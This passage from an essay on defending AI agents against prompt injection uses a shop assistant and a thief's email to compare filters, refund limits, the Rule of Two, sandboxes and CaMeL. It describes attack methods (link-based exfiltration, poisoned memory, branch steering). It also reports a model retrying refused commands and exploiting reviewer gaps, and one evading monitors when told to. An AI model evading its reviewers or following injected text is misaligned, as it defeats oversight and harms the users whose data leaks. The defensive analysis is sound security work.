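A filter on the agent's actions has more evidence to work with. Even if it can't detect that the email is a lie, it can flag an attempt to send several hundred addresses to a website the shop has never used. OpenAI's version, Safe Url, checks whether information from a conversation is about to reach a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. With Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

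Action filters make mistakes too. If the courier really opens a new claims page, the first upload to it looks just like the theft. A filter that checks for long lists may miss a thief who asks for one address at a time.

An agent can weaken a filter by trying again after a refusal. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a reviewer model that can refuse commands that would run outside a restricted area. In a test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round refusals in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. It mostly retried a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in the reviewer's set-up, which was poor. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round a refusal. Such persistence would help an attacker because every retry gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake, though the test didn't involve a hostile email.

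### False alarms

Most emails are harmless, so even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a shop gets 10,000 emails a month, ten of them hostile. A filter that catches 90% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 109 alarms, of which nine are real. An employee who checks the flagged emails will find nothing wrong with about eleven in twelve, and may start approving them without reading them.

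The shop could make the filter less sensitive, but the filter would then miss more attacks. The shop could also have the filter block every suspicious email automatically, which would mean ignoring about 100 genuine customers. This problem was extreme with the PIGuard filter, which nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

Developers sometimes openly accept that their filters will block harmless work when they think the danger justifies it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company made its cybersecurity filters broad because the model had become more capable, and that it expects them to keep blocking some harmless work. They make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's filters did at launch, but still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5. These filters target requests for hacking help, not injections,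 so we can't use them to estimate how often an email filter would interrupt the shop.

A filter can also take a milder step than blocking. Opus 5.5 passes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. The shop's filter could let the assistant summarize a suspicious email but not act on it, which would make a false alarm much less disruptive.

### Logs and failed tool calls

If the thief's email gets past everything else, the shop may still notice what happened. David C recommends keeping enough records to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and its use of tools. He singles out failed tool calls. An attacker will probably have to refine his attack, and early versions may make the assistant request a tool it can't use or a file that doesn't exist. An alert on such failures could warn the shop before the attack succeeds.

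Monitoring for failures works only while the attacker is still guessing. The finished EchoLeak attack sent data out through an approved service. The thief at the shop may not cause any failures either, since the assistant is allowed to upload files. To catch him, someone would have to look for unusual successes, such as the first upload to a new address. Keeping full records also creates a risk, because the log will contain customers' messages that a thief might want.

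OpenAI now monitors every tool call GPT-6 Astra makes in its external products, which it says takes significant computing power. The monitor looks for misaligned behaviour, where the model acts against what its users or developer want. An agent that obeys an attacker might show the same signs. Inside the company, a similar monitor alerts people who can stop the agent's work.

Such monitors partly rely on reading the model's reasoning, which has become a less dependable method. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating details. In some tests Astra evaded the company's internal monitors, but OpenAI had instructed it to. An attacker's email would first have to persuade the model to evade them.

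### What the developers measure

Four large developers describe similar layers of defense, but they measure different things. Microsoft combines hardened system prompts and spotlighting with a detection service called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which uses fixed rules instead of a model's judgment to restrict where information can flow.

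| Developer | Layers | What one or more of its published tests count |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Hardened prompts, marking, detection service | Documents that made the model return a planted keyword |
| Google | Marking of emails, protections outside the model | Injections that a swarm of attacking agents got past the model, with the outer protections off |
| OpenAI | Training against an automated attacker, checks on outgoing data, monitoring of tool use | Single queries resisted, and scenarios in which an attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
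| Anthropic | Training, filters on incoming text and on actions, human red team | Attempts or scenarios that succeed, with and without safeguards |

The results with safeguards are more useful to someone who buys the finished product. If the shop builds its own assistant on a developer's model, it may not get the filters used in the developer's own software. In that case, the result for the model alone is a better guide.

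Companies can also change what they measure from one model to the next. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI published one injection test for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, which used known attacks on connectors (links to services such as email). By September, OpenAI had dropped its connector test because recent models passed nearly all of it.

### Results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming agent. Astra resisted indirect injections in 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%, so failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. It also resisted 99.99% of users' direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions.

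OpenAI had also used GPT-Red in training, so Astra may do well partly because training exposed it to this attacker's style. To address this in its jailbreak tests, OpenAI included attackers it had kept out of training. The tests used both fixed prompts and conversations in which the attacker replied to refusals. In the conversational test, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts.

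Gray Swan, an outside evaluator, tested injections using 1,810 attacks from its contest rounds in early 2026. The attacks covered coding, computer use and other tools, with goals such as stealing data or making unauthorized payments. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was tested with safeguards enabled, so its figure doesn't separate the model's own resistance from the effect of the safeguards. The attacks were also a fixed set that wasn't adapted to Astra's replies.

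In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board full of instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra never followed them, although it engaged with the board in 27% of runs. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to bring out such behaviour. If it based those revisions on Sol's failures, the comparison overstates Astra's advantage.

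Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the new model more resistant. Resisting injections is separate from refusing malicious requests from users, which Opus 5.5 did at the lowest rate of the models in Anthropic's agent tests.

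Attacks already succeeded very rarely against Opus 5, the July model that Opus 5.5 had to match. On Gray Swan's benchmark, they succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, according to Anthropic's card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rates for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. For Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, the rate within 15 attempts was 16.5%.

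The same passage gives 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's card gives 27.0%. Both companies used Gray Swan's attacks and allowed 15 attempts, but they may have selected different attacks or used different settings. The gap between Astra's 8.5% on one card and Opus 5's 2.0% on the other might therefore reflect differences between the tests as much as between the models.

Anthropic's results for browser agents are even better. Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 scenarios, which led The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. "Solved" is too strong, because by the rule of three, zero successful attacks in 129 independent scenarios are consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, and that bound applies only to attackers like the one in the test. The improvement is still remarkable if it holds up against human attackers.

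### How much the safeguards add

The clearest published comparison of attack success with and without safeguards is older, from the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that combined and adapted known techniques, making 100 attempts in each environment. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The last column divides the rate with improved safeguards by the rate for the model alone, to estimate what share of the attacks that work on the model alone also get past the safeguards.

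| Model | Model alone | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards | Share that the improved safeguards miss (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 18% |

The original safeguards hardly helped Opus 4.5, but the improved ones stopped more than four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The attacker could adapt to each set-up, so the attacks weren't identical and the last column is approximate. Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate was still a meaningful risk.

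Safeguards help less against an attacker with many attempts. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, little more than a quarter lower. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed even without safeguards, so the setting can matter more than the filters.

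For Opus 4.8, a later model, safeguards cut the success rate of attacks in the browser from 31.5% to 0.5% per attempt.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose the shop has three layers, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. One attack in a thousand gets through.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks beat every layer because they contain nothing any layer can recognize. At least 5% then get through, fifty times as many as before. The shop wouldn't notice the difference by testing its layers separately, because each layer could miss those 5% and about one in nineteen of the rest and still have an overall miss rate of 10%. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind would barely reduce the share that gets through, though it would have cut the earlier 0.1% to 0.01%.

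The 5% is the share of attacks that got through in a test. The thief can exceed that rate once he learns which kind gets through, because he can then send only that kind.

Errors can also overlap partly. For two layers that each miss a share $m$ of attacks, with a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks ($m$ = 10%) and their misses are independent, both layers miss 1% of attacks. A correlation of 0.1 between their misses nearly doubles that to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

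The layers will probably miss some of the same attacks. Developers often build filters from language models, which learn from much the same human writing as the model they protect. If both have learned that a polite email with a manager's approval is usually genuine, both may accept the thief's story. A developer might also train the model and the filter on attacks from the same automated attacker, leaving both without examples of the attacks it failed to find. The missing facts matter even more, because a layer that reads only the email can't tell whether the manager approved the upload, whatever its design.

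The evidence for shared errors is mostly indirect. Persuasion raised compliance in three companies' models in the Wharton experiment, and Gray Swan's organizers found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models too. In Anthropic's office shop, the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same model, and the manager approved most requests for lenient treatment. All three suggest that an attack that works on one model will often work on a second, but none tested a filter and a model on the same attacks.

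Anthropic's browser test comes close to measuring whether the safeguards and the model fail on the same attacks. The improved safeguards missed roughly 18% of the attacks that fooled Opus 4.5. If they missed the same share of all the other attacks, their errors would be independent of the model's, but a rate of only 5% would mean serious overlap. Anthropic's post doesn't include the miss rate for the other attacks, although a company that logs every filter decision could easily calculate it.

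The layers don't have to miss the same attacks. A filter trained on the attacks that fool the model could catch those better than it catches others, and the combination would then do better than the independent calculation predicts. The shop can also choose layers that use different information. A lie about the manager would affect a layer that reads the email, but not one that checks only where the file is going or one that checks whether the courier has ever needed a customer list before.

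### The cost to the attacker

OpenAI objects to relying on input filters alone, and uses both training and Safe Url as layers of defense. David C similarly recommends marking outside text because it makes attacks harder, but warns buyers about any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection.

Making attacks harder is useful even when determined attackers can still succeed. An attacker trying to steal data by email has to write a message that both gets past the filter and persuades the model. A blunt demand may persuade the model but trigger the filter, while a vague, friendly note may pass the filter but have no effect on the model. EchoLeak met both requirements, but it took skilled researchers and several flaws in other software.

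Layers are also more useful with monitoring, because an attacker who keeps trying eventually gets through unless somebody notices him. The table applies the earlier formula to a shop that permanently blocks an attacker once it notices a failed attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt | Overall chance if the shop notices 5% of failures | Overall chance if it notices 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 18% |
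| 1% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |

Catching ten times as many failed attempts helps about as much here as cutting the attack's success rate to a tenth. For a small shop, an alert on failed uploads may well cost less than lowering that rate.

This calculation assumes that the thief practises on the shop. He could instead open his own account with the same assistant provider, test hundreds of versions of the email there, and send the shop only the best one. The shop's log would then show a single email and a successful upload. The provider could notice the practice because it can see all its accounts. If he practises on an open model on his own computer, no company can see him, but he can't be sure that what works there will work on the shop's assistant.

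## Limiting what a persuaded system can do

### A limit on refunds

A thief who sends the shop only his best email may get past every filter, so the shop also needs to limit what he gains if he succeeds. It can do this with deterministic controls, which are rules that ordinary code enforces outside the model, where nothing the model writes can change them.

Suppose the shop's payment code refuses to refund more than $50 to any one account, and a dishonest customer holds 20 accounts. He can get at most $1,000, whatever he talks the assistant into. If only one in a hundred of his stories works, he needs more attempts to reach $1,000 than if they all work, but the limit is the same.

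The bound holds only if the payment code keeps the count, because a customer could persuade the assistant to ignore a limit in the system prompt. The limit also has to cover the whole life of the account, because if it resets every month, the bound is $1,000 a month. The code has to record each refund before it considers the next one, or two requests that arrive together could both pass the check. Finally, the assistant must have no other way to give money away. In Anthropic's office shop, the agents handed out store credits as well as refunds, so a limit on refunds alone would have missed part of the loss.

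The number of accounts is probably the weakest assumption. If opening an account takes only an email address, a program could open 1,000 accounts and raise the bound to $50,000. The shop can make extra accounts less useful by refunding only paid orders, and only to the card used for payment.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker can affect only his own accounts. Someone who plants text in a product review that the assistant reads when serving every customer might trigger refunds to honest customers. He wouldn't receive the money, but with 10,000 customers the shop could lose $500,000. A refund limit of $500 a day for the whole shop would contain that loss, but an attacker could use up the day's allowance and leave honest customers waiting for a member of staff.

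OpenAI has limits like these in mind when it compares an agent to a customer service worker whose software limits refunds and flags possible phishing emails. The comparison leaves out scale. A worker may handle fifty conversations a day, while an agent can handle thousands at once, so a per-refund limit that is safe for a worker may be far too loose for an agent.

A limit on refunds protects only money. Preventing the assistant from giving a stranger a customer's address requires a separate control.

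### Permissions that follow the text

The general rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is that a component should have only the access its task requires. An assistant's task changes with every message, so the access it needs changes too. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. This rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

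Under this rule, the shop's assistant loses its upload tool as soon as it opens an email from outside, because a stranger has no right to upload the shop's files. The thief's request for the customer list then fails even if it persuades the assistant, so nobody has to detect the lie. But the rule also blocks a genuine request from the courier, which a member of staff would have to handle.

The lower privileges have to last as long as the email can influence the model, normally until the software starts a fresh prompt. Agents that keep notes between sessions make this harder. In a 2026 SC Media article, a writer at the security firm Sophos warns that a poisoned memory entry is a backdoor that loads in every session, and advises companies to log changes to an agent's memory as security events.

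Refunds don't fit the rule neatly, because no customer has permission to issue one. The $50 limit is a compromise that gives each customer access to a small amount of the shop's money, and the shop accepts that some people will abuse it.

NVIDIA similarly recommends giving an agent the same permissions as the person using it. This would have helped with some workplace agents NVIDIA assessed, which held one employee's access keys but answered anyone on the network.

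### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

To steal the customer list, the thief needs the assistant to read his email, open the list and send it out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes this combination as exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and a way to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three, and that people who connect tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding the combination.

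Developers can easily overlook a route by which data can leave, because an agent doesn't need an email tool to send it. It can send data by loading an image from a web address, as in EchoLeak. When researchers reported such flaws, vendors usually closed the route, according to Willison. People who mix tools from different suppliers don't have a vendor to do this for them. In one case, a single connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, had all three properties. It could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish changes where an attacker could see them.

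Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should do no more than two of the following: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or through another reliable check. The table gives Meta's hypothetical examples.

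| Agent | What it may do freely | What its developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Read the web and use the customer's private details | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned |
| Web research assistant | Read the web and send requests to any site | The browser runs in isolation without the user's logged-in accounts |
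| Internal coding agent | Use and change company systems | A filter checks who wrote each piece of data before the agent reads it |

An agent can also change its set-up partway through a task. In Meta's example, the agent starts with access to the open web and no private data, then turns off outside communication before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because hostile text from the web may still be in the prompt.

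The refund assistant does all three things, so Meta's rule calls for supervision. A $50 limit caps the loss but doesn't show whether a refund is proper. Looking up the courier's delivery record would come closer to the "reliable means of validation" that Meta accepts in place of human supervision, at least for lamps that arrived late.

Willison's trifecta concerns data theft, so it doesn't cover refund fraud. A customer who lies about a lamp to get a refund needs only a system that reads the message and is able to issue payments. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, raised a related objection at a 2026 conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. He said that attacks had already worked with only two of the three properties present, and that both rules help reduce damage but are not complete defences.

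Meta's version partly answers him, because it counts any change to a system, including a payment. But a research assistant without access to private data could still fill in web forms for an attacker. Meta says the rule is meant to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. A developer who only counts properties has therefore misread the rule, but counting them is still a quick way to find the designs that most need attention.

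### Checking outgoing links

OpenAI reaches similar conclusions through source-sink analysis, a method that security engineers already used for ordinary software. A developer lists all the sources and sinks, then looks for paths from sources to sinks. The shop's sources include customers' messages, couriers' notes and the inbox, and its sinks include refunds, uploads and links.

Links are hard sinks to secure because a web address can carry data to whoever owns the site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted address and finish at the attacker's. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that users would learn to click through them.

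Safe Url checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, gathered by a program that has no access to anyone's conversations. If the address is in the index, the agent can load it automatically. An address just constructed from a customer's details won't be there, so the agent has to find another source or the user has to approve the link.

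The check works because an address that existed before the conversation is very unlikely to contain secrets from it. Data could still leak through the choice of addresses. In principle, an attacker could publish a set of ordinary pages in advance and learn something from which ones the agent opened, though leaking a customer list this way would take many requests. The check protects against quiet leaks through links, but as OpenAI points out, it doesn't make a page's content trustworthy, and the agent can still believe whatever the page claims.

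### Sandboxes and permitted commands

An agent that writes and runs programs can take too many potentially harmful actions for anyone to list, so developers run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the files it can read or change and the computers it can contact. NVIDIA recommends blocking all outbound connections by default and permitting only those the task needs, using controls that the agent can't access.

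In NVIDIA's tests, when such controls were missing, testers could get an agent to open a direct connection to the machine it ran on, and then work there themselves. With the controls in place, they had to do everything by talking to the agent, which was slower and less reliable. They still extracted passwords and access keys, because the agent could read these and repeated them in the chat. NVIDIA concludes that agents should never have access to lasting secrets. If a task needs a credential, the agent should get one that expires soon and works for little beyond that task.

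Lists of permitted commands can make an attacker's work easier. Fogel said this happened in some attacks because the commands the agent needed were already approved. NVIDIA explains how this can happen. A coding agent has to run tests and install software packages, but both commands execute whatever code the test or package contains. An attacker who can influence that code can do almost anything through a command that looks routine. Even a tool that only writes files can be dangerous if another program later runs one of them.

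The objection is sound, but it applies mainly to permissions that are too broad. "Run a test" permits an unlimited number of actions, whereas "look up the delivery date for this order number" permits one. SC Media describes a stricter arrangement called the sealed tool. The agent chooses a tool and fills in its parameters, but a separate program holds the password and makes the request in a fixed form, so the agent can't change where the request goes. The shop could build most of its assistant this way because the assistant needs few tools. A coding agent needs general commands, so its safety depends more on what the sandbox contains.

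A sandbox also doesn't stop an assistant from misusing the access it has been given. If the assistant is allowed to read the customer list and contact the thief's site, it can send him the list without escaping the sandbox. Network restrictions can fail, as they did for an OpenAI agent in September 2026, so companies need to test them too.

### Six design patterns

Sandboxes restrict an agent from outside. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build restrictions into the agent's own design. All six follow the principle that after a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The shop examples in the table are adapted from the paper's where possible.

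| Pattern | How it works | At the shop | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A customer's question leads to her order page or the password page | Get the model to pick the wrong item |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | The owner asks for today's deliveries to go to the courier, and the plan fixes the recipient | Change what the email says |
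| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | One model per email decides whether it contains an invoice | Get its own email misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | The planner replies to "address 1" without seeing the address | Change the address behind that name |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program, which may call a second model to read outside text | The program finds an email, extracts a date and updates the calendar | Change the date |
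| Context-minimization | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | A plea for a discount becomes a search for current offers, and the model sees only the results | Affect the search |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of application. For a customer service chatbot, they suggest the action-selector and context-minimization patterns. With context minimization, a customer can still write a moving story about his lamp, but the model has no access to the story when it quotes a price.

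That works well for discounts, which depend on the shop's offers. It works less well for refunds, because the software needs the customer's account unless another source, such as the courier's record, shows what happened.

The researchers accept that these designs stop an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks, in return for restrictions that hold however an attack is worded. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which useful agents developers can protect now.

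### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL is the most developed example of the code-then-execute pattern. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023.

Suppose the shop's owner tells her assistant, "Send the courier the document it asked for in yesterday's email." CaMeL would proceed roughly as follows:

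1. **Planning.** A privileged model sees the owner's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program to find the email, extract the name of the document and the courier's address, fetch the document and send it.
2. **Reading.** A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the name and the address. The program stores them as variables, and the privileged model never sees them.
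3. **Tracking.** An interpreter, the software that runs the program, attaches tags to each value to record where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from a value carries the tags along, so an address taken from an outside email counts as untrusted.
4. **Checking.** Before each tool call, an ordinary function looks at the tool, the values it would receive and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

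Willison's original pattern covered only planning and reading. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding the flaw in it. If the thief has written yesterday's email, he can name the customer list as the document and give his own address. The program then sends him the list while following only the steps the owner asked for. With CaMeL's tags, a rule could prevent this by allowing the assistant to send a document only to people listed in its tags as readers, which the thief isn't. The shop could also have the software ask the owner about any unknown address.

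Planning requires a capable model, but a small one can extract an address from an email. A company could therefore run the quarantined model on its own computers and use an outside supplier only for the planner, which never receives the private text.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's central guarantee, control-flow integrity. A control-flow plan is a program that determines which tools an agent calls, and in what order, based on the results it gets along the way. An agent has control-flow integrity if it stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside text can influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a branch.

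If CaMeL's interpreter works as designed, no wording of an email can add a tool call to the program, however many versions the attacker tries. A filter that stops 99% of attacks doesn't offer this guarantee, because an attacker can search for the 1% that get through. This is why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in security.

The guarantee depends on the interpreter and the rules being correct. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that other researchers found a gap in the interpreter, which can leave a value marked as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition. Suppose a program first sets "approved" to no, then changes it to yes if an email contains a certain word. When the word is absent, "approved" keeps its trusted tag, although the email has determined its value. Developers can repair such gaps in ordinary code once they find them.

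Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules. A rule that lets the assistant send any document to any address would leave the owner with Willison's original problem. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, writes that he has trouble thinking these rules through and worries about asking ordinary users to do it.

Even good rules don't stop the assistant from repeating false claims. If the owner asks for a summary of the inbox, it can include the thief's false claim that the manager gave approval. The program has called only the tools it should, yet the owner may believe the summary and upload the customer list herself. Meta likewise says that its Rule of Two doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answer, which it classes as a less serious outcome, but how serious it is depends on what the reader does next. The shop can reduce the danger by showing which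 email each claim came from, though the owner still has to decide whether to believe it.

CaMeL also trusts the user, and at the refund desk the user is the one lying. The shop can treat the customer's message as outside data instead. A trusted program written by the shop could have the quarantined model extract the order number and decide whether the complaint is about lateness or damage. For a late lamp, the program checks the courier's record and refunds up to $50, so being persuasive doesn't help the customer. For a damaged lamp, there is no record to check, so the quarantined model has to judge the story. A good liar can still steer it towards a refund, but the limit caps each refund at $50.

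### Test results and completed tasks

Published comparisons generally favour CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that on AgentDojo's simulated office and travel tasks, CaMeL was far more secure than spotlighting, repeating the user's request, or limiting the available tools, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks.

For their own study of multi-agent systems, they adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent passes work to specialists, such as one for email and one for files. Combining 97 ordinary tasks with 35 attacker goals gave 949 attacks on each model. The researchers set no rules on individual tool calls, so the results below show the effect of separating planning from reading. "Multi-CaMeL" is their extended version of CaMeL.

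| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 withstood every attack unaided, so this test can't show what CaMeL adds for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as evidence of general robustness, because attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model in large competitions. The argument for CaMeL's safety comes from its design, and the table is mainly a check that the software does what that design implies.

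The few attacks that got past CaMeL exploited the way agents pass requests to each other. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinator got the applicants' details from a database agent, correctly treated them as untrusted, and put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. But the messaging agent treated the whole request as an instruction from its user. The summary still contained a line that an attacker had planted in the database, so the messaging agent also emailed the details to an outsider, even though every agent had followed its own rules.

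Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask, any such system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool will break the guarantee for some request. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, like a parameterized query, and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that finds no delivery record under one order number can decide to try another, while a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step.

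### Screens and longer plans

Fixing the plan in advance is much harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program that covers whatever might appear, including pop-ups and failed clicks. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Roughly half the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

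The resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, and some small open models improved by up to 19%. Performance here means the chance that at least one of several attempts completes a task, so a user who gets only one attempt may see worse results. Still, the agents did better than one might expect, given that their planner never sees the screen.

Rules on individual tool calls help less when an agent works by clicking on a screen. A function can check the recipient of an email, but a click at some point on the screen may close a window or buy a lamp. Foerster and colleagues call the remaining danger branch steering, in which an attacker deceives the agent into following a branch already in its program. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice if the program has a branch that clicks on cookie notices. The researchers tried comparing the screen with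 the page's underlying code and asking a second vision model, and they showed how an attacker could get round each check. Such an attack deceives the agent about what it is looking at without adding a step to its plan, much as a customer deceives the shop's assistant by falsely reporting a damaged lamp.

Another successor tackles rules that concern a whole plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, translate the planner's program into a diagram of every path it could take, then use a program called a model checker to test the rules on all of them before any tool runs. One of their rules covers payments:

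$$\mathbf{AG}\bigl(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\bigr)$$

The letters **AG** mean "at every step on every path". Under this rule, whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted data. The shop could write a similar rule requiring the program to check the courier's record before issuing any refund. If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns the offending path and the planner tries again. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only on reaching the payment, perhaps after many expensive steps. Nikolaou and colleagues simplify loops in the diagram so that the check always finishes, but as a result it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

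### Approval by people

Most of these designs rely on a person when the rules don't settle a case, so their protection in those cases depends on how attentive that person is. Meta requires human supervision for agents with all three properties, Safe Url shows a warning for unknown links, and CaMeL can prompt a person about unknown recipients.

Several of the designers doubt that people will review approval requests carefully. OpenAI says frequent warnings train users to click without thinking, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect tired or overloaded reviewers to approve unsafe actions. Willison points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message in 2025, when he was jet-lagged. These expectations are reasonable, but none of these sources measures how often people approve an agent's bad actions. Researchers could test this by planting improper requests among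 ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewers catch after an hour, a day and a month.

Until somebody runs one, the shop can at least ask for approval less often. If its assistant handles 1,000 refunds a month and only 40 exceed $50, an employee who reviews only those 40 has time to check each one. She should also see facts from the shop's own records, such as the amount, the destination and the courier's report, and not just the assistant's explanation. An assistant that has been persuaded by a false story will probably repeat it to her, exposing her to the same persuasion. OpenAI's link check does better here because it shows the user the exact data that would be sent.

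### Adoption and the cost of restriction

Companies have mostly adopted the simpler controls. OpenAI applies Safe Url in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and its research agent, and runs small applications made in ChatGPT in a sandbox that prompts for consent to unexpected communications. Most coding agents come with some kind of sandbox, according to SC Media, though users often have to switch it on. According to the same article, no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern. The article's author works for a security vendor and recommends other measures, but any of those products' makers could easily refute the claim if it were false.

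One likely reason is that the restrictions make agents less useful. SC Media argues that people want agents to read their data, understand outside information and take action, which is the same dangerous combination as in the trifecta. It also says that trials fail when companies restrict agents too tightly, but gives no figures. The losses measured by Peters-Gill and colleagues and by Foerster and colleagues support the argument better, since few customers would accept an agent that can do little more than half of what a competitor's can.

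Those losses may shrink as models improve. Stronger models lost less in the multi-agent tests, presumably because their plans cover more possibilities. But the trend wasn't perfectly regular, and five models are too few to project it forward. Better planning also can't help when nobody could have foreseen the next step.

How much these limits interfere with useful work depends mostly on the job. A lamp shop gets the same few requests every day, so its developer can give the system fixed tools, a refund limit and a short list of permitted recipients, and most customers will never notice. Someone who wants one assistant to manage her email, bank account and travel can't say in advance everything it will need to do, so each restriction that protects her will sometimes block a task she wanted done.
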